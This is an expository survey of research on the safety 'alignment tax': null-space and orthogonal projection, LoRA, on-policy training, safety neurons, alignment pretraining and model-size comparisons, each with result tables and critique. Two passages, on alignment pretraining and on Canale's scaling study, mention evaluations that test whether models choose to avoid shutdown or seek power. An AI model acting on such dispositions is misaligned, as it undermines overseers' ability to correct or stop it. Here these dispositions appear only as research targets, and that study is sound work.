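*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces NSPO, a method meant to prevent damage to the model during training rather than repair it afterwards, as averaging does. NSPO is a form of null-space projection, which removes from each weight update the part that would change the model's behaviour on chosen reference inputs.

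Most of a language model's weights belong to linear layers, which multiply a list of numbers for each token by a weight matrix W. Let the columns of K be the lists that reach a layer when the model works on general tasks. If an update Δ satisfies ΔK = 0, then

$$(W + \Delta)K = WK,$$

so the layer's output on those tasks stays the same. The method has four steps:

1. The developer runs the starting model on 1,000 questions about common sense, mathematics and programming, and records K for each layer.
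2. A standard matrix decomposition of $KK^{\top}$ finds the directions in the layer's input space and how strongly the general questions use each one. The developer keeps the directions that they barely use, as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$.
3. The model writes several answers to a harmful prompt, a safety classifier scores them, and GRPO calculates a gradient for W in the usual way.
4. The developer multiplies this gradient by $\hat U \hat U^{\top}$, which deletes everything that would act on the heavily used directions, and applies what is left.

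For example, suppose a layer has two inputs, one output and weights of (3, 2). General questions always produce the input (1, 0), which gives an output of 3. A harmful prompt produces (1, 1), which gives 5, and safety training has to lower that output to 3. An ordinary update of (−1, −1) does so in one step but also lowers the general output from 3 to 2. The projected update is (0, −1). Two such steps lower the harmful output to 3 and leave the general output at 3.

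If the deleted directions covered every recorded input exactly, and training changed only these matrices, the model would behave identically on the recorded questions however far its weights moved. In practice, the cutoff between used and unused directions is approximate, and other questions are protected only if they use the same directions. Niu and colleagues prove that a small enough projected step never sets back the safety objective, but the step might not advance it either. If safety depended entirely on directions that general tasks use, nothing would remain of the step after projection, and safety and capability would conflict in that particular network.

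Niu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 11,000 safety prompts. The table compares NSPO with DPO trained on safety labels from the same source. All figures are percentages, and higher is better except in the last row.

| Test | Llama before | Llama, DPO | Llama, NSPO | Qwen before | Qwen, DPO | Qwen, NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.4 | 62.6 | 76.4 | 81.7 | 80.7 | 82.0 |
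| MATH (competition problems) | 27.6 | 22.9 | 27.1 | 74.8 | 74.3 | 75.1 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 5.7 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 37.8 | 35.6 | 39.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 13.4 | 10.7 | 13.4 | 24.1 | 26.1 | 24.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.8 | 57.8 | 63.6 | 71.7 | 71.4 | 71.7 |
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 96.2 | 93.6 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 94.5 | 94.3 |
| HarmBench (harmful answers) | 7.5 | 5.7 | 0.2 | 13.8 | 18.3 | 0.5 |

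With NSPO, neither model lost a full point in mathematics, and their programming scores barely changed. The largest loss was 2.9 points on AlpacaEval, for Llama. That loss is odd because some of the reference questions came from the project behind AlpacaEval, so that skill should have been among the best protected. The main results include no test of mistaken refusals, which could have increased without affecting any of these scores.

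DPO is a weak baseline here because it made Llama only slightly safer and Qwen less safe. GRPO, the algorithm that NSPO modifies, is a better comparison. Without a KL penalty, GRPO made the models safe but considerably damaged their general skills. Adding the penalty prevented much of this damage but left the models much less safe than GRPO alone did. Replacing the penalty with projection largely preserved both safety and general skills. This is likely because the KL penalty keeps the model close to its old answers even on harmful prompts, where those answers need to change, while projection protects only the directions that general questions use.

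Projection also has a tradeoff, because recording a larger number of general questions leaves fewer unused directions. Niu and colleagues report that going from about 500 to 2,000 questions improved general skills on average but made the model less safe. Results on individual tests were less consistent, with the rate of harmful answers rising from 0.6% to 1.2% on one set of attacks and falling from 0.2% to zero on another. Any tradeoff of this kind comes from the learner, because changing the number of recorded questions doesn't change what the developers want from the model.

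Each training step took only 5 to 8% longer than with unpenalized GRPO, and less time than with the KL penalty.

### Orthogonal gradient projection

Sun and colleagues, who treat safety training as continual learning, protect far fewer directions. They calculate how a small change in all the weights would affect the model's error on a set of helpful answers, and do the same for a set of truthful answers. This gives two directions in weight space. After making them perpendicular unit vectors u₁ and u₂, they subtract from each safety gradient g the parts that lie along them:

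$$\tilde g = g - (g \cdot u_1)\,u_1 - (g \cdot u_2)\,u_2.$$

The remaining update leaves both errors unchanged to a first approximation. Because the subtraction ignores the sign, it also blocks any reduction in those errors that safety training would otherwise have made. Unlike NSPO's protection, this one weakens as the weights change, so Sun and colleagues recalculate the two directions every 5 steps for DPO and every 30 for supervised fine-tuning.

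They compared this method with averaging, low-rank updates and replay on the same 10,000 safety examples. The results below are for supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions, such as a word limit. StrongReject and WildChat are sets of harmful prompts on which safer answers score higher.

| Update | Llama IFEval | Llama StrongReject | Llama WildChat | Qwen IFEval | Qwen StrongReject | Qwen WildChat |
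|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 67.3 | 56.6 | 15.8 | 64.3 | 44.8 | 16.0 |
| Ordinary | 43.3 | 99.9 | 59.4 | 51.9 | 95.5 | 65.8 |
| Averaging | 62.1 | 83.3 | 36.0 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 50.0 |
| Low-rank | 16.8 | 99.9 | 80.8 | 29.4 | 100.0 | 69.9 |
| Replay | 59.2 | 75.7 | 17.6 | 56.9 | 73.2 | 35.2 |
| Orthogonal projection | 57.7 | 94.5 | 45.8 | 64.0 | 97.1 | 63.6 |

For Qwen, projection recovered nearly all of the 12 points lost on IFEval while keeping safety about the same, so almost the entire loss came from the learner. For Llama, it recovered 14 of the 24 points lost but lowered both safety scores, so some of the recovery may have come from reduced safety.

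A baseline for the partial recoveries is to choose at random between the original model and the ordinary safety-trained one. For Llama, a random choice with the same StrongReject score as averaging would score about 52 on IFEval, while averaging scored 62. With the same StrongReject score as projection, the random choice would score 46, while projection scored 58. Averaging and projection also beat the random choice when safety is measured with WildChat. Replay does slightly better than the random choice for Llama on StrongReject but worse in the other three comparisons, so it protected IFEval mostly by weakening the safety training.

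The choice of reference answers also matters. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen with DPO and protected only helpfulness, accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 3.3% to 1.9%. It barely changed when they protected truthfulness, either alone (3.2%) or along with helpfulness (3.4%). A skill may therefore get little protection if nobody thinks to include it in the reference answers.

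### Low-rank updates

A low-rank update adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. In the usual method, LoRA, a rank of 16 reduces the number of trainable parameters for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix from 16.8 million to about 131,000. This restriction might help the model keep its old skills.

In the table above, however, low-rank training did far more damage than ordinary training, with Llama's IFEval score falling from 67 to 17. With DPO alone, Llama scored 59 on IFEval after low-rank updates and 41 after ordinary updates, though its StrongReject score was 10 points lower with low-rank updates. With supervised fine-tuning alone, it scored 51 on IFEval after low-rank updates and 57 after ordinary updates.

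Low rank limits how many directions a matrix can change in, but not how far it can move in each. One large change in a direction that many skills use can do more harm than thousands of small changes in other directions. The poor results could also come from the learning rate or the rank, so they don't rule out a low-rank method that works well. The rank that Lin and colleagues needed depended on which layers they applied LoRA to. When they applied it to just one type of layer, only a rank of 512 gave reasonable alignment. When they also applied it to the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, a rank of 16 was enough.

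### Learning from the model's own answers

PPO and GRPO are on-policy methods, meaning that the model learns from answers it has just written. In supervised fine-tuning, it usually learns to copy someone else's. On-policy training might cause less forgetting because it can stop once the behaviour is right. GRPO compares each answer's reward r with the mean reward for a group of answers to the same prompt:

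$$\hat A = \frac{r - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

Suppose a model writes eight answers, and the six safe ones earn 1 and the two unsafe ones earn 0. Each safe answer has a value of +0.58 and each unsafe one has a value of −1.73, so training makes the safe answers more likely. If all eight are safe, their differences from the mean are zero and the prompt no longer changes the model, apart from any KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning would keep pushing the model towards the reference wording even if its own refusal was already good.

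This fits the finding by Xie and colleagues that safety training did less damage when a model had first rewritten the examples in its own words. Their experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so the benefit may come from training on familiar text rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

On-policy training can still do a lot of damage, as GRPO without a KL penalty and Safe RLHF, which uses PPO, both did in the NSPO experiments. Safe RLHF lowered Qwen's MATH score from 74.8% to 44.6% and also made the model easier to attack, which suggests poor settings or a poor reward model. Lin and colleagues found a better tradeoff when the model trained on its own best answers than with DPO, which learns from a fixed dataset. They warn that the comparison is unfair to DPO because it doesn't directly optimize the reward they measured. A fair test would train two copies of one model to the same level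 of safety, one on-policy and one on fixed answers, and compare how much capability each lost.

### Ordinary training that erodes safety

Forgetting also happens in the other direction. A small example shows how training on harmless tasks can gradually erode safety in the way that *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* describes. Let x measure movement that helps with a new task and y movement in a direction to which safety is sensitive. Suppose the training error is −x + xy. At the start, where x and y are both zero, the error falls fastest along x alone, so a projection that blocked movement along y would have nothing to remove. Once x has grown, lowering y also reduces the error. After a short training time t,

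$$x \approx t, \qquad y \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}t^2.$$

Damage proportional to y² therefore grows with t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

A projection calculated only at the start would miss this drift. Sun and colleagues saw something similar when they protected capabilities. Qwen's SimpleQA accuracy was 3.4% when they updated the directions every five steps, but 1.5% when they never updated them, no better than the 1.6% without projection. NSPO also calculates its directions only once, but its condition holds for updates of any size, at least on the recorded questions.

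*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* describes the fragility of safety as "an intrinsic geometric property of gradient descent on curved manifolds". Gradient descent is part of the learner, so this could be true without the tasks conflicting. The result holds only when the training error curves towards the sensitive directions, as it does in the example. The proof doesn't depend on the older skill being safety. If the older skill were mathematics and the new one refusal, the same argument would imply an alignment tax.

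The experiments test only part of the theory. They used models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters and seven training datasets, and all the training made the models more harmful. When training could change every weight, the overlap between the weight changes and the sensitive directions distinguished most of the dangerous datasets from the safe ones. LoRA training showed no such clear relationship. The researchers did not measure the curvature because doing so required too much computation.

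### Neurons that safety and helpfulness share

Some experiments do find a conflict inside the network. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the activity of individual neurons in Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Gemma-7b before and after safety training, and ranked the neurons by how much their activity had changed. Copying the activity of the top 20,000 neurons, about 3 to 6% of the total, from the safety-trained model into the earlier one reproduced more than 90% of the safety improvement. Copying the activity of the same number of random neurons had no such effect.

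They then trained separate models for harmlessness and helpfulness. Many of the neurons that changed most were the same in both models, while training for reasoning mainly affected others. To test whether the shared neurons mattered, they copied the activity of about 15,000 of them from one model into the other as it generated answers. The table shows how this changed the scores from two automatic judges.

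| Model | Harm, helpful activity copied into safe model | Helpfulness, same swap | Harm, safe activity copied into helpful model | Helpfulness, same swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | +9.7 | +9.3 | −12.9 | −3.5 |
| Mistral-7b | +7.4 | +7.3 | −11.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-7b | +2.8 | +2.1 | −8.3 | −2.9 |

In all three models, the two kinds of training needed different activity from the same neurons. However, these neurons don't fix the tradeoff between helpfulness and safety, which depended on the direction of the swap. In Mistral-7b, copying in the helpful activity increased harm about as much as helpfulness, while copying in the safe activity reduced harm by 11.9 points and helpfulness by only 1.1 points.

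The choice of test prompts may explain much of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Chen and colleagues measured both on BeaverTails, a dataset for testing models with harmful requests. A more helpful answer to a request for help making a weapon is often more harmful, so any system that must refuse such requests will lose that kind of helpfulness. It can still be just as helpful with Python, because a neuron can be active on one prompt and inactive on another.

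The training method made this kind of flexibility harder because it left the original weights alone and learned one multiplier for each neuron, with the same multipliers applied to every prompt. Training that can change all the weights has more ways to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Chen and colleagues say that the effect of full fine-tuning on these neurons is unknown. The reasoning neurons were mostly different, so the overlap doesn't readily explain losses in mathematics either.

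### Adding safety data during pretraining

Developers can avoid some of the conflict between old skills and new behaviour by teaching both at once. *Alignment Pretraining* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. In one version, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents in which AI systems face a high-stakes decision and behave well. Each test question offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. Adding the synthetic documents lowered the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions from textbooks that the documents had not covered.

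The effect survived later training. After the same fine-tuning and DPO, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the other model 9%. Adding the documents only near the end of pretraining also worked. These are the capability scores after fine-tuning and DPO, as percentages:

| When the documents were added | MMLU | ARC Easy | GSM8K | PIQA | IFEval | Average of seven tests |
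|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 53 | 85 | 35 | 66 | 62 | 49 |
| Throughout | 51 | 74 | 30 | 55 | 62 | 45 |
| Last 9% of training | 47 | 83 | 37 | 58 | 62 | 47 |
| Last 1% of training | 47 | 83 | 36 | 63 | 61 | 47 |

(ARC Easy consists of school science questions, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects.)

*Alignment Pretraining* describes the average loss of 2 to 4 points as minimal, but the 11-point losses on both ARC Easy and PIQA are large. Which benchmarks suffered also depended on when the documents were added. Adding them throughout training mainly hurt ARC Easy and PIQA, while adding them late hurt MMLU and left ARC Easy almost intact. This pattern is hard to explain if good behaviour itself requires giving up one of these skills. However, the order of the data also changed in the version with documents throughout, and the researchers could not afford to repeat the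 runs to see how much scores vary by chance.

They also trained a model on the same amount of text about AI systems behaving badly. That model would be a good control, but the main table of capability scores doesn't include it.

### Losses that remain

A loss that the task imposes should appear with every method and in every model that reaches the same level of safety. IFEval scores come closest to this pattern. In their main comparison, Sun and colleagues trained 30 models with different combinations of update rule and training stage, and every one scored lower on IFEval than its starting model. But the losses ranged from less than half a point to 50 points, and the smallest was in a very safe model, Qwen with orthogonal projection. In the pretraining experiment, IFEval scores hardly changed.

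Scores on AdvGLUE, which tests language understanding on deliberately altered text, fell in all 15 Qwen models. In Llama, DPO with orthogonal projection raised the AdvGLUE score from 46.3 to 49.6, while the StrongReject score rose from 56.6 to 85.9. NSPO barely lowered mathematics and programming scores, which fell sharply under some other methods.

Llama's losses in instruction following are harder to eliminate. It lost 2.9 points on AlpacaEval with NSPO, and between 3.5 and 9.6 points on IFEval with orthogonal projection, depending on the training stage. These results come from different versions of Llama and different tests, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Obeying a word limit on a harmless question doesn't obviously conflict with refusing a harmful one, so the learner is more likely than the task to be the cause.

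## Comparisons across model sizes, families and training data

A larger network can represent more policies than a smaller one of the same design. If limited capacity causes part of the alignment tax, larger models should lose less performance from the same safety training. To test this, researchers train several sizes of a model in the same way and compare how much performance each one loses.

### Two early size sweeps

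Askell and colleagues used a long prompt as their safety measure and compared its effects on seven models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. All seven had the same ratio of width to depth and the same amount of pretraining text. In one test, versions with extra training on Python code wrote short programs. The smaller models solved fewer problems with the prompt than without it, but the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, solved more. On Lambada, the prompt lowered accuracy slightly, with no clear trend across sizes.

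Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, made a similar comparison with RLHF. They averaged accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language. Without worked examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the average for small models and raised it for the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. With worked examples, the two large models did about as well after RLHF as before.

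Much of the gain may therefore come from learning how to respond to a question given without examples, which worked examples in the prompt can also teach. The programming results fit this explanation. RLHF raised the 52-billion-parameter model's score, but adding a couple of code examples to the original model's prompt raised it slightly more than RLHF did.

Capacity may not be the only reason that small models lost and large ones gained. The human feedback came mainly from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited large models better. The multiple-choice questions also used a format that tended to help large models and hurt small ones. The large models improved on six of the seven tests, and the exception, TriviaQA, asks for a written answer rather than a multiple choice. A set of tests with more written answers might have shown a smaller gain.

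Size alone does not prevent losses, as the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model's lower DROP scores after PPO show.

Bai and colleagues found a clearer effect of capacity in their reward models. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did worse than chance at picking the more harmless answer, and one trained only on harmlessness comparisons did worse than chance at picking the more helpful answer. When they trained on both and gave harmlessness ten times its usual weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. A network that can't tell them apart has to apply one rule to both, so it loses helpfulness on reasonable requests when developers emphasize harmlessness. The comparisons and weights were the same at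 both sizes, so the extra loss in the small model came from the learner.

### Safety training at three sizes

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three reasoning models on DirectRefusal, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every weight, made all three safer but worse at reasoning. LoRA with a rank of 1, which limits the change in each matrix to a single direction, made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to its original level. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen got slightly worse at programming and the Llama slightly worse at competition mathematics, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen improved.

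Ordinary fine-tuning on DirectRefusal damaged reasoning at every size tested, from 7 billion parameters in these results to 32 billion in the model that Huang and colleagues tested. Changing the update rule largely prevented the damage at the three sizes where Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried it. They measured safety only with direct harmful requests, so their results don't show how well the models would resist disguised ones.

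LoRA's success here seems to conflict with the experiments by Sun and colleagues, where it greatly reduced instruction following. Xue and Mirzasoleiman offer a possible explanation. In their simplified theory, a low-rank update protects an old skill best when refusal needs few directions in weight space and the old skill uses many. If the rank is higher than refusal needs, the damage is roughly proportional to the excess rank divided by the number of directions the old skill uses. They expected reasoning to use more directions than instruction following, and LoRA did stop helping when they gave safety training to an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

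### Size and forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning

Most later size sweeps involve fine-tuning for other purposes. They are still relevant, because forgetting seems to cause much of the tax. Their results conflict:

- *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that small models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining, while larger ones kept more. Making even 1% of the new training data pretraining text reduced the loss.
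- *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters forgot much less than one with half a billion when both trained on a few language pairs.
- *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites a study by Luo and colleagues in which forgetting got worse as models grew.
- Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on science questions. The larger models started with better general skills, but the tradeoff between learning the new task and keeping old skills was the same at all three sizes. (They cite Luo and colleagues for the opposite trend, that larger models forget less.)

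Training settings may explain some of the disagreement. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) also examined the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and found that it could forget catastrophically, but that with suitable settings it learned about as much of the new task with little or no forgetting. High learning rates did the most damage. The main sweep in *RL's Razor* used no learning rate below 10⁻⁵ for supervised fine-tuning, which is twice the rate that gave Zhang and colleagues their best balance in safety training. Lower rates might have revealed a better tradeoff, although the studies also used different new tasks.

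A model seems to need some minimum capacity to learn without forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that practising on text the model had written itself greatly reduced forgetting, but only large enough models avoided it entirely. Most of those experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, so they don't show what the minimum is for a chatbot. A model can be too small to hold both the old and new skills, and a larger one can still forget because of its training settings.

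### Families and training data

Models of similar size can react very differently to the same training. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) further trained seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on mixtures of general text and legal or medical text. They measured many skills and habits before and after, and found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting, except in citing sources, where smaller models lost more.

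The families differed more clearly. After supervised fine-tuning on the legal mixture, scores for following instructions fell by 13.5% of their original value in Llama models, but by only 2.1% in Qwen and 2.9% in Gemma. Gemma's scores for general knowledge and skill fell the most, by 11.3%, while Qwen's stayed stable. However, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 16.4% on tests in several languages, even though it kept its scores for knowledge and instruction following.

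Sun and colleagues found that safety training reduced Llama's instruction following more than Qwen's with most update rules. Thede and colleagues saw the same difference after training that had nothing to do with refusal. Llama's instruction following may simply be easy to damage, in which case learning to refuse is not the main cause of the loss. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different Qwen generations. Thede and colleagues also used the same settings for every model family, which may have suited Llama badly.

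Replacing the legal mixture with the same amount of general instruction data reduced some losses and increased others, so the unfamiliar subject was not the main problem.

Zhang and colleagues gave safety training to DeepSeek models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and compared the results with STAR1-R1 and RealSafe-R1, which two other teams had made by safety-training the same models on different data. Zhang and colleagues' models had the highest average reasoning scores at both sizes and refused far fewer harmless questions. They were much harder to attack than STAR1-R1 and at least about as hard to attack as RealSafe-R1, which was trained on 15,000 safety examples compared with their 1,000. Because the starting models were the same, the differences came from the data and the training. Greater safety therefore does not explain RealSafe-R1's lower reasoning scores.

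*aiXamine* reaches a similar conclusion from finished models. Within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, its scores rose almost in proportion to size up to about 4 billion parameters and more slowly after that. Models with the same architecture but different later training often differed more in safety and usefulness than models from unrelated developers. None of these comparisons includes a version from before safety training, so they can't show how much a model lost in that training. *Alignment Pretraining* found that pretraining data can matter too, but it tested only one model size.

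### Reasoning and truthfulness in raw models

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, makes a much stronger claim about size. Amin collected public test scores for 63 raw models from 16 families, using HellaSwag to measure reasoning and TruthfulQA to measure truthfulness. For each pair of neighbouring sizes in a family, Amin calculated

$$\gamma = \frac{\text{change in TruthfulQA score}}{\text{change in HellaSwag score}}.$$

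From OLMo-1B to OLMo-7B, for instance, the HellaSwag score rose by 13.9 points and the TruthfulQA score stayed at 31.1%, so γ is zero. In most families, γ was negative between small models and positive between large ones. Amin calls the negative range the "alignment tax" regime, and argues that width, data and architecture determine the size at which a family leaves it:

| Family | Models | Size at which γ changes sign (billions of parameters) |
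|---|---|---|
| OPT | 8 | 0.12 |
| Cerebras | 6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-Neo | 4 | 1.3 |
| BLOOM | 6 | 1.7 |
| Pythia | 8 | 3.5 |
| Falcon | 3 | 7.0 |
| Phi | 4 | None found |
| Qwen3 | 5 | None found |

This is not an alignment tax in the sense of a loss caused by a safety requirement, because none of the 63 models had safety training and Amin does not compare any model with a safer version of itself. Even if a 1-billion-parameter model reasons better and repeats more misconceptions than a smaller one, making it more truthful would not necessarily harm its reasoning.

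The negative values also depend heavily on one test, TruthfulQA. HellaSwag scores rise steadily with size, so the sign of γ depends mostly on whether TruthfulQA scores rise or fall as models grow. As Askell and colleagues note, TruthfulQA was designed so that larger models would do worse. A very small model may not have learned a popular misconception well enough to repeat it. Amin found negative relationships only in pairs of tests that included TruthfulQA. HellaSwag scores rose together with scores for science questions, common sense and general knowledge at nearly every size.

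In some families, it is uncertain whether the correlation even changes sign. Across all eight Pythia models, the correlation between the two scores is −0.989. Two of these models are well above the 3.5-billion-parameter threshold, so truthfulness can't have recovered much in them. Amin's 95% interval for the threshold runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion, past the largest Pythia model at 12 billion. The OPT threshold is about the size of the smallest OPT model, so the scores should rise together across nearly the whole family. Yet Amin reports a correlation of −0.428 for OPT. A second weakening that Amin describes, between 30 and 72 billion parameters, might explain part of this, but it would also mean that passing the threshold does not guarantee that the scores rise together.

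Amin says that finding no change of sign in a family of at least five models, spanning 0.1 to 10 billion parameters, would weaken the claim. Qwen3 comes close to meeting this condition, with five models and no change, but Amin places Qwen3's threshold at or below its smallest model. The same explanation could apply to any family whose scores always rise together.

The evidence that better data removes the conflict comes largely from comparing generations of Qwen. Here "coupling" refers instead to the similarity between a model's internal representations of reasoning prompts and of truthfulness prompts. It was 0.025 in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 0.830 in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3. But the developers changed more than the data between generations, and Amin acknowledges that the comparison is "not a controlled ablation", which would change one ingredient at a time.

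### Dividing the scores by width

To show that narrow networks cause the conflict, Amin divided both test scores by each model's width. The correlation then changed from negative to positive in all five families tested, going from −0.989 to +0.963 in Pythia.

Simple arithmetic can produce this result without any effect of width on behaviour. Take three invented models, each twice as wide as the one before:

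| Width | Reasoning | Truthfulness | Reasoning ÷ width | Truthfulness ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 45 | 30 | 45 |
| 2 | 45 | 40 | 22.5 | 20 |
| 4 | 60 | 35 | 15 | 8.75 |

The original scores have a correlation of −1, because truthfulness falls by 5 points whenever reasoning rises by 15. After the division, the correlation is about +0.98. Width quadruples while reasoning doubles, so the last two columns both fall. They are strongly correlated because both now mostly reflect the width of each model.

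Amin acknowledges that dividing by a shared, growing number can create a spurious positive correlation, and responds with a separate measurement at the output projection, the matrix that turns a model's last internal representation into a score for every possible next token. In Pythia-1B, the similarity between reasoning and truthfulness was 0.725 before this matrix and 0.639 after it. With a wider projection, it was 0.805. Amin concludes that the output layer is too narrow to express both abilities at once.

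This measurement avoids the division problem but has others. Amin does not describe how to construct the wider projection, so other researchers can't easily check the result. Higher similarity between two sets of outputs also doesn't mean that the model answers either kind of question more accurately. And the drop appeared only in Pythia-1B, one of the three models tested. In the smaller Pythia-410M and the larger Pythia-2.8B, the output projection raised the similarity by 0.15. A shortage of width in Pythia-1B is surprising because it has fewer and wider layers than its neighbours. Amin's explanation is that a projection can fail to keep up when the two abilities are just starting to merge, but one model is weak evidence for that.

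A direct test would take a family of models that differ in width but not in training data or parameter count, give them all the same safety training, and measure how much capability each one loses.

### Effort to reach a safety target

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, gave the same corrective training to raw Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Canale preregistered the study, which means publishing the methods and the rule for interpreting the results in advance. For each unwanted behaviour, the study measured how much training a model needed to reach a fixed target, and fitted the curve

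$$B(N) = a N^{\alpha},$$

where N is the number of parameters and B is the computing power used in training. The exponent α shows how quickly the effort grows. If α is 1, a model twice as large needs twice the compute. Each training example also costs more compute in a larger model, so an α of 1 means that the number of examples stays the same.

| Behaviour | Target | α | Interval used for the verdict |
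|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | At most 10% false answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Stated dispositions | At most 5% risky answers | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Sycophancy | At most 55% agreement with the user's stated view | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |

(Stated dispositions are answers to questions about matters such as seeking power or resisting shutdown.)

By the fitted curve for dispositions, the largest model is 144 times as large as the smallest but needs only about 11 times as much compute and about a thirteenth as many examples. Under Canale's rule, scaling helps with truthfulness and dispositions, because the whole interval for each exponent lies below 0.9. Sycophancy is undetermined, even after two extra runs at 72 billion parameters moved its exponent to 0.83.

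The result for truthfulness depends partly on the target. Before any correction, the smallest model gave false answers 53% of the time and the largest 12%, so the largest started almost at the 10% target. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's own error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, with an interval from 0.10 to 1.00 that no longer supports a conclusion. The exponent for dispositions hardly changed under the same check.

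The curves also get steeper among the larger models. An exploratory fit gave a local exponent of 0.99 for dispositions at 72 billion parameters, so effort may be growing almost in proportion to model size at that scale. A repeat on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters led to the same two conclusions, but the one about dispositions depended on including the smallest model.

None of these exponents measures lost capability. Canale treats the capability lost at a fixed safety level as a separate quantity and does not fit an exponent for it. In Leike's terms, training effort is part of the development tax, while lost capability is a performance tax. For example, if one model needs 1,000 examples and keeps all its skills, while another needs 100 but loses 1.5 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, only the second has a performance tax.

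Canale did use MMLU as a safeguard, counting a correction as successful only if the score stayed within 2 points of where it began. This check missed smaller losses and any that MMLU does not detect. The undetected losses could be large, because MMLU is multiple-choice and *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* found that most forgetting appeared in tests where the model has to write its answer.

The safeguard did reveal a tax in the smallest model, which lost capability during the correction. It reached the truthfulness and disposition targets within the 2-point limit in only one of six runs. The smallest Qwen3 model never reached either target. These results agree with the losses that Bai and colleagues saw in small models. However, Canale used one low-rank method with one learning rate at every size, so gentler training might have worked even for these two models.

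### What a size trend says about the task

The task frontier is the same whether the learner has a million parameters or a trillion. When researchers give two sizes of model the same requirement and the same tests, the task's part of the tax cancels out of the comparison:

$$\text{tax}_1 - \text{tax}_2 = [G_1(d) - G_1(\infty)] - [G_2(d) - G_2(\infty)] + \text{measurement error}.$$

Here $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the learner's gaps of the two models. If the tax shrinks as models grow, the whole change comes from the learners or from measurement. Suppose the task imposes a tax of 3 points. A small model whose gap widens by 8 points has a tax of 11, and a large model whose gap narrows by 4 points has a tax of −1. The 12-point difference shows that the learner matters a great deal, but we can't work out the 3 points that the task imposes from the two taxes or the trend between them.

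A tax that stays the same at every model size is just as hard to interpret, because it could come from the task or from data, settings or a prompt that all the models share. The small loss on Lambada is an example, since scores there are sensitive to formatting. Young's proposed test, which looks for a tax rate that levels off as models get wider, has the same weakness.

Comparing model sizes can rule out the explanation that the safety requirement alone forced a small model's score down. If a large model meets the requirement and outscores the small model as it was before safety training, then a model can be safe and score at least as high as the small model originally did. But a network of the small model's size might be unable to do this. Researchers can't use this argument for the most capable models, because there is no stronger safe model to compare them with.

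## What deployed models show about refusals and dual-use knowledge

Since June 2026, the AI company Anthropic has offered its most capable models in pairs with identical weights, called Fable and Mythos. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only organizations that Anthropic has vetted can use it. Because the weights are the same, any real difference between their scores comes from the safeguards.

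### The same weights with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, an announcement from September 2026, includes one such pair of scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. When Fable's safeguards flag a task, an older model usually takes over, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. If the safeguards intervene in a share q of the tasks, and Mythos would solve a share m of those tasks and the replacement model a share o, the loss is

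$$q\,(m - o).$$

Since m − o can't exceed 1, the safeguards must have intervened in at least 5.1% of the tasks, unless chance explains some of the difference. If Mythos would have solved 60% of the flagged tasks and the replacement 30%, the safeguards would have intervened in 17% of all tasks. On a related science test, Anthropic gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model, and errors of that size could produce a 5-point difference by chance alone.

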